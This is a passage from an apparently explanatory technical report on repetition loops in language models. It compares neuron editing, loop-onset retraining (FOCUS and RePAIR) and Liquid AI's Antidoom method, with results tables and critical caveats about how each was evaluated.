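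To check whether LoopGuard harmed other abilities, Xu and colleagues tested it on questions that require combining facts from long documents. The F1 score was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache, so the test showed no visible harm. They did not report the quality of the lists and stories in the loop test. The final loop rule uses the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compression as LoopGuard's own detector, so LoopGuard is likely to do well by that rule. LoopGuard intervened nearly five times per response on average, so the models kept returning to repetition after being interrupted.

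### Editing single neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove the tendency to loop by editing a few neurons in four Gemma 4 models. They recorded a looping response, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the next repeated token, and tested changes to the neurons with the highest estimates.

In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in 128 responses. But the researchers had used those same prompts and random seeds to choose the neuron. The edit did not reliably prevent loops in 96 new responses. It removed five loops but caused three, reducing the total from six to four, and the number of responses that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

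Other edits did better on new responses. Disabling three of the 430,080 neurons in E4B cut loops from 18 to 2 out of 96, and disabling 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model cut them from 13 to 3. Neither model showed a clear loss on general benchmarks. However, every loop in this test came from rewordings of the prompts used to select the edits, so the results are weak evidence about other tasks.

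With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edits to the two larger models mostly replaced one failure with another. Each row of the table covers 48 responses to three difficult prompts.

| Model | Version | Detected loops | Still correcting itself at the limit | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26 billion | edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31 billion | original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
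| 31 billion | edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edited models repeated exact phrases less but also finished less often. Many prompts asked for facts that the models seemed unable to recall, such as episode titles, and suppressing a repeated phrase doesn't provide the missing fact. A standard repetition penalty of 1.15 helped the 26-billion-parameter model far more than the edit did, raising the number of natural endings to 29 without the edit and 32 with it. The two smaller models nearly always finished at these lengths.

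### Retraining where the loop begins

A loop may depend on only one or two token choices. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, located the start of each loop in a model's output, replaced the loop's first two tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The loop rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. A program can't do this during ordinary generation, because it can recognize the start of a loop only after the text has repeated, but the method can be used in training.

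RePAIR applies the idea to pruned models, which loop more than the originals. Removing part of each layer and retraining raised the loop rate from 5.9% to 12.4% with nucleus sampling. RePAIR collects looping texts from the pruned model, cuts each one just before the loop and has the original model write a better continuation. It then trains the pruned model on both versions:

loss = max(0, m + loss on the good continuation − loss on the looping one)

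The loss reaches zero when the model scores the good continuation higher by a margin of m. FOCUS, a companion method, trains the pruned model to imitate the original's predictions, with extra weight on tokens to which the original assigns very high or very low probability. The table gives results for a pruned Llama-3.1-8B. MAUVE measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, with a maximum of 1.

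| Training | Loop rate (CREP) | Perplexity | Accuracy on other tasks | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 7.3% | 21.69 | 60.39% | 0.61 |
| With RePAIR | 2.23% | 22.05 | 61.36% | 0.68 |
| With FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.57% | 23.12 | 60.86% | 0.73 |

Loops became much rarer, and the only measured drawback was slightly worse prediction of real text. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, improved. But the continuations were only 100 tokens long, which leaves little room for a loop to develop. In a pruned Llama-2-13B, the combined method reduced Rep-3 to 2.24%, below the 2.62% for human text, so it may suppress some useful repetition.

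The model developer Liquid AI narrows the training to a single token in its Antidoom method, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026). The company collects responses in which a passage of at least 60 characters in total repeats four or more times. It finds the first token of the first repeat, takes up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions, and trains the model to prefer them at that position. The tokens that most often started a repeat were ordinary words such as "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The company limits how often each appears in the training data because suppressing them too strongly damages reasoning.

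The loop rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. Liquid AI says the model's evaluation scores also improved because fewer answers were lost to loops.

Lazaridis and colleagues tried the method on a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 20,000 training pairs. On 400 prompts meant to provoke loops, the number of looping responses fell from 181 to zero, and the model kept its accuracy on seven benchmarks. Longer training left 26 looping responses and sharply lowered six of the seven scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, where the procedure yielded only 2,080 pairs, the number of looping responses did not change.

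The best Qwen version had a loop rate of zero, and its natural endings rose from 95 to 189 of the 400 responses. More than half of the responses were still unfinished. Of the 181 prompts that had led to loops, 113 still produced a response that ran to the token limit.
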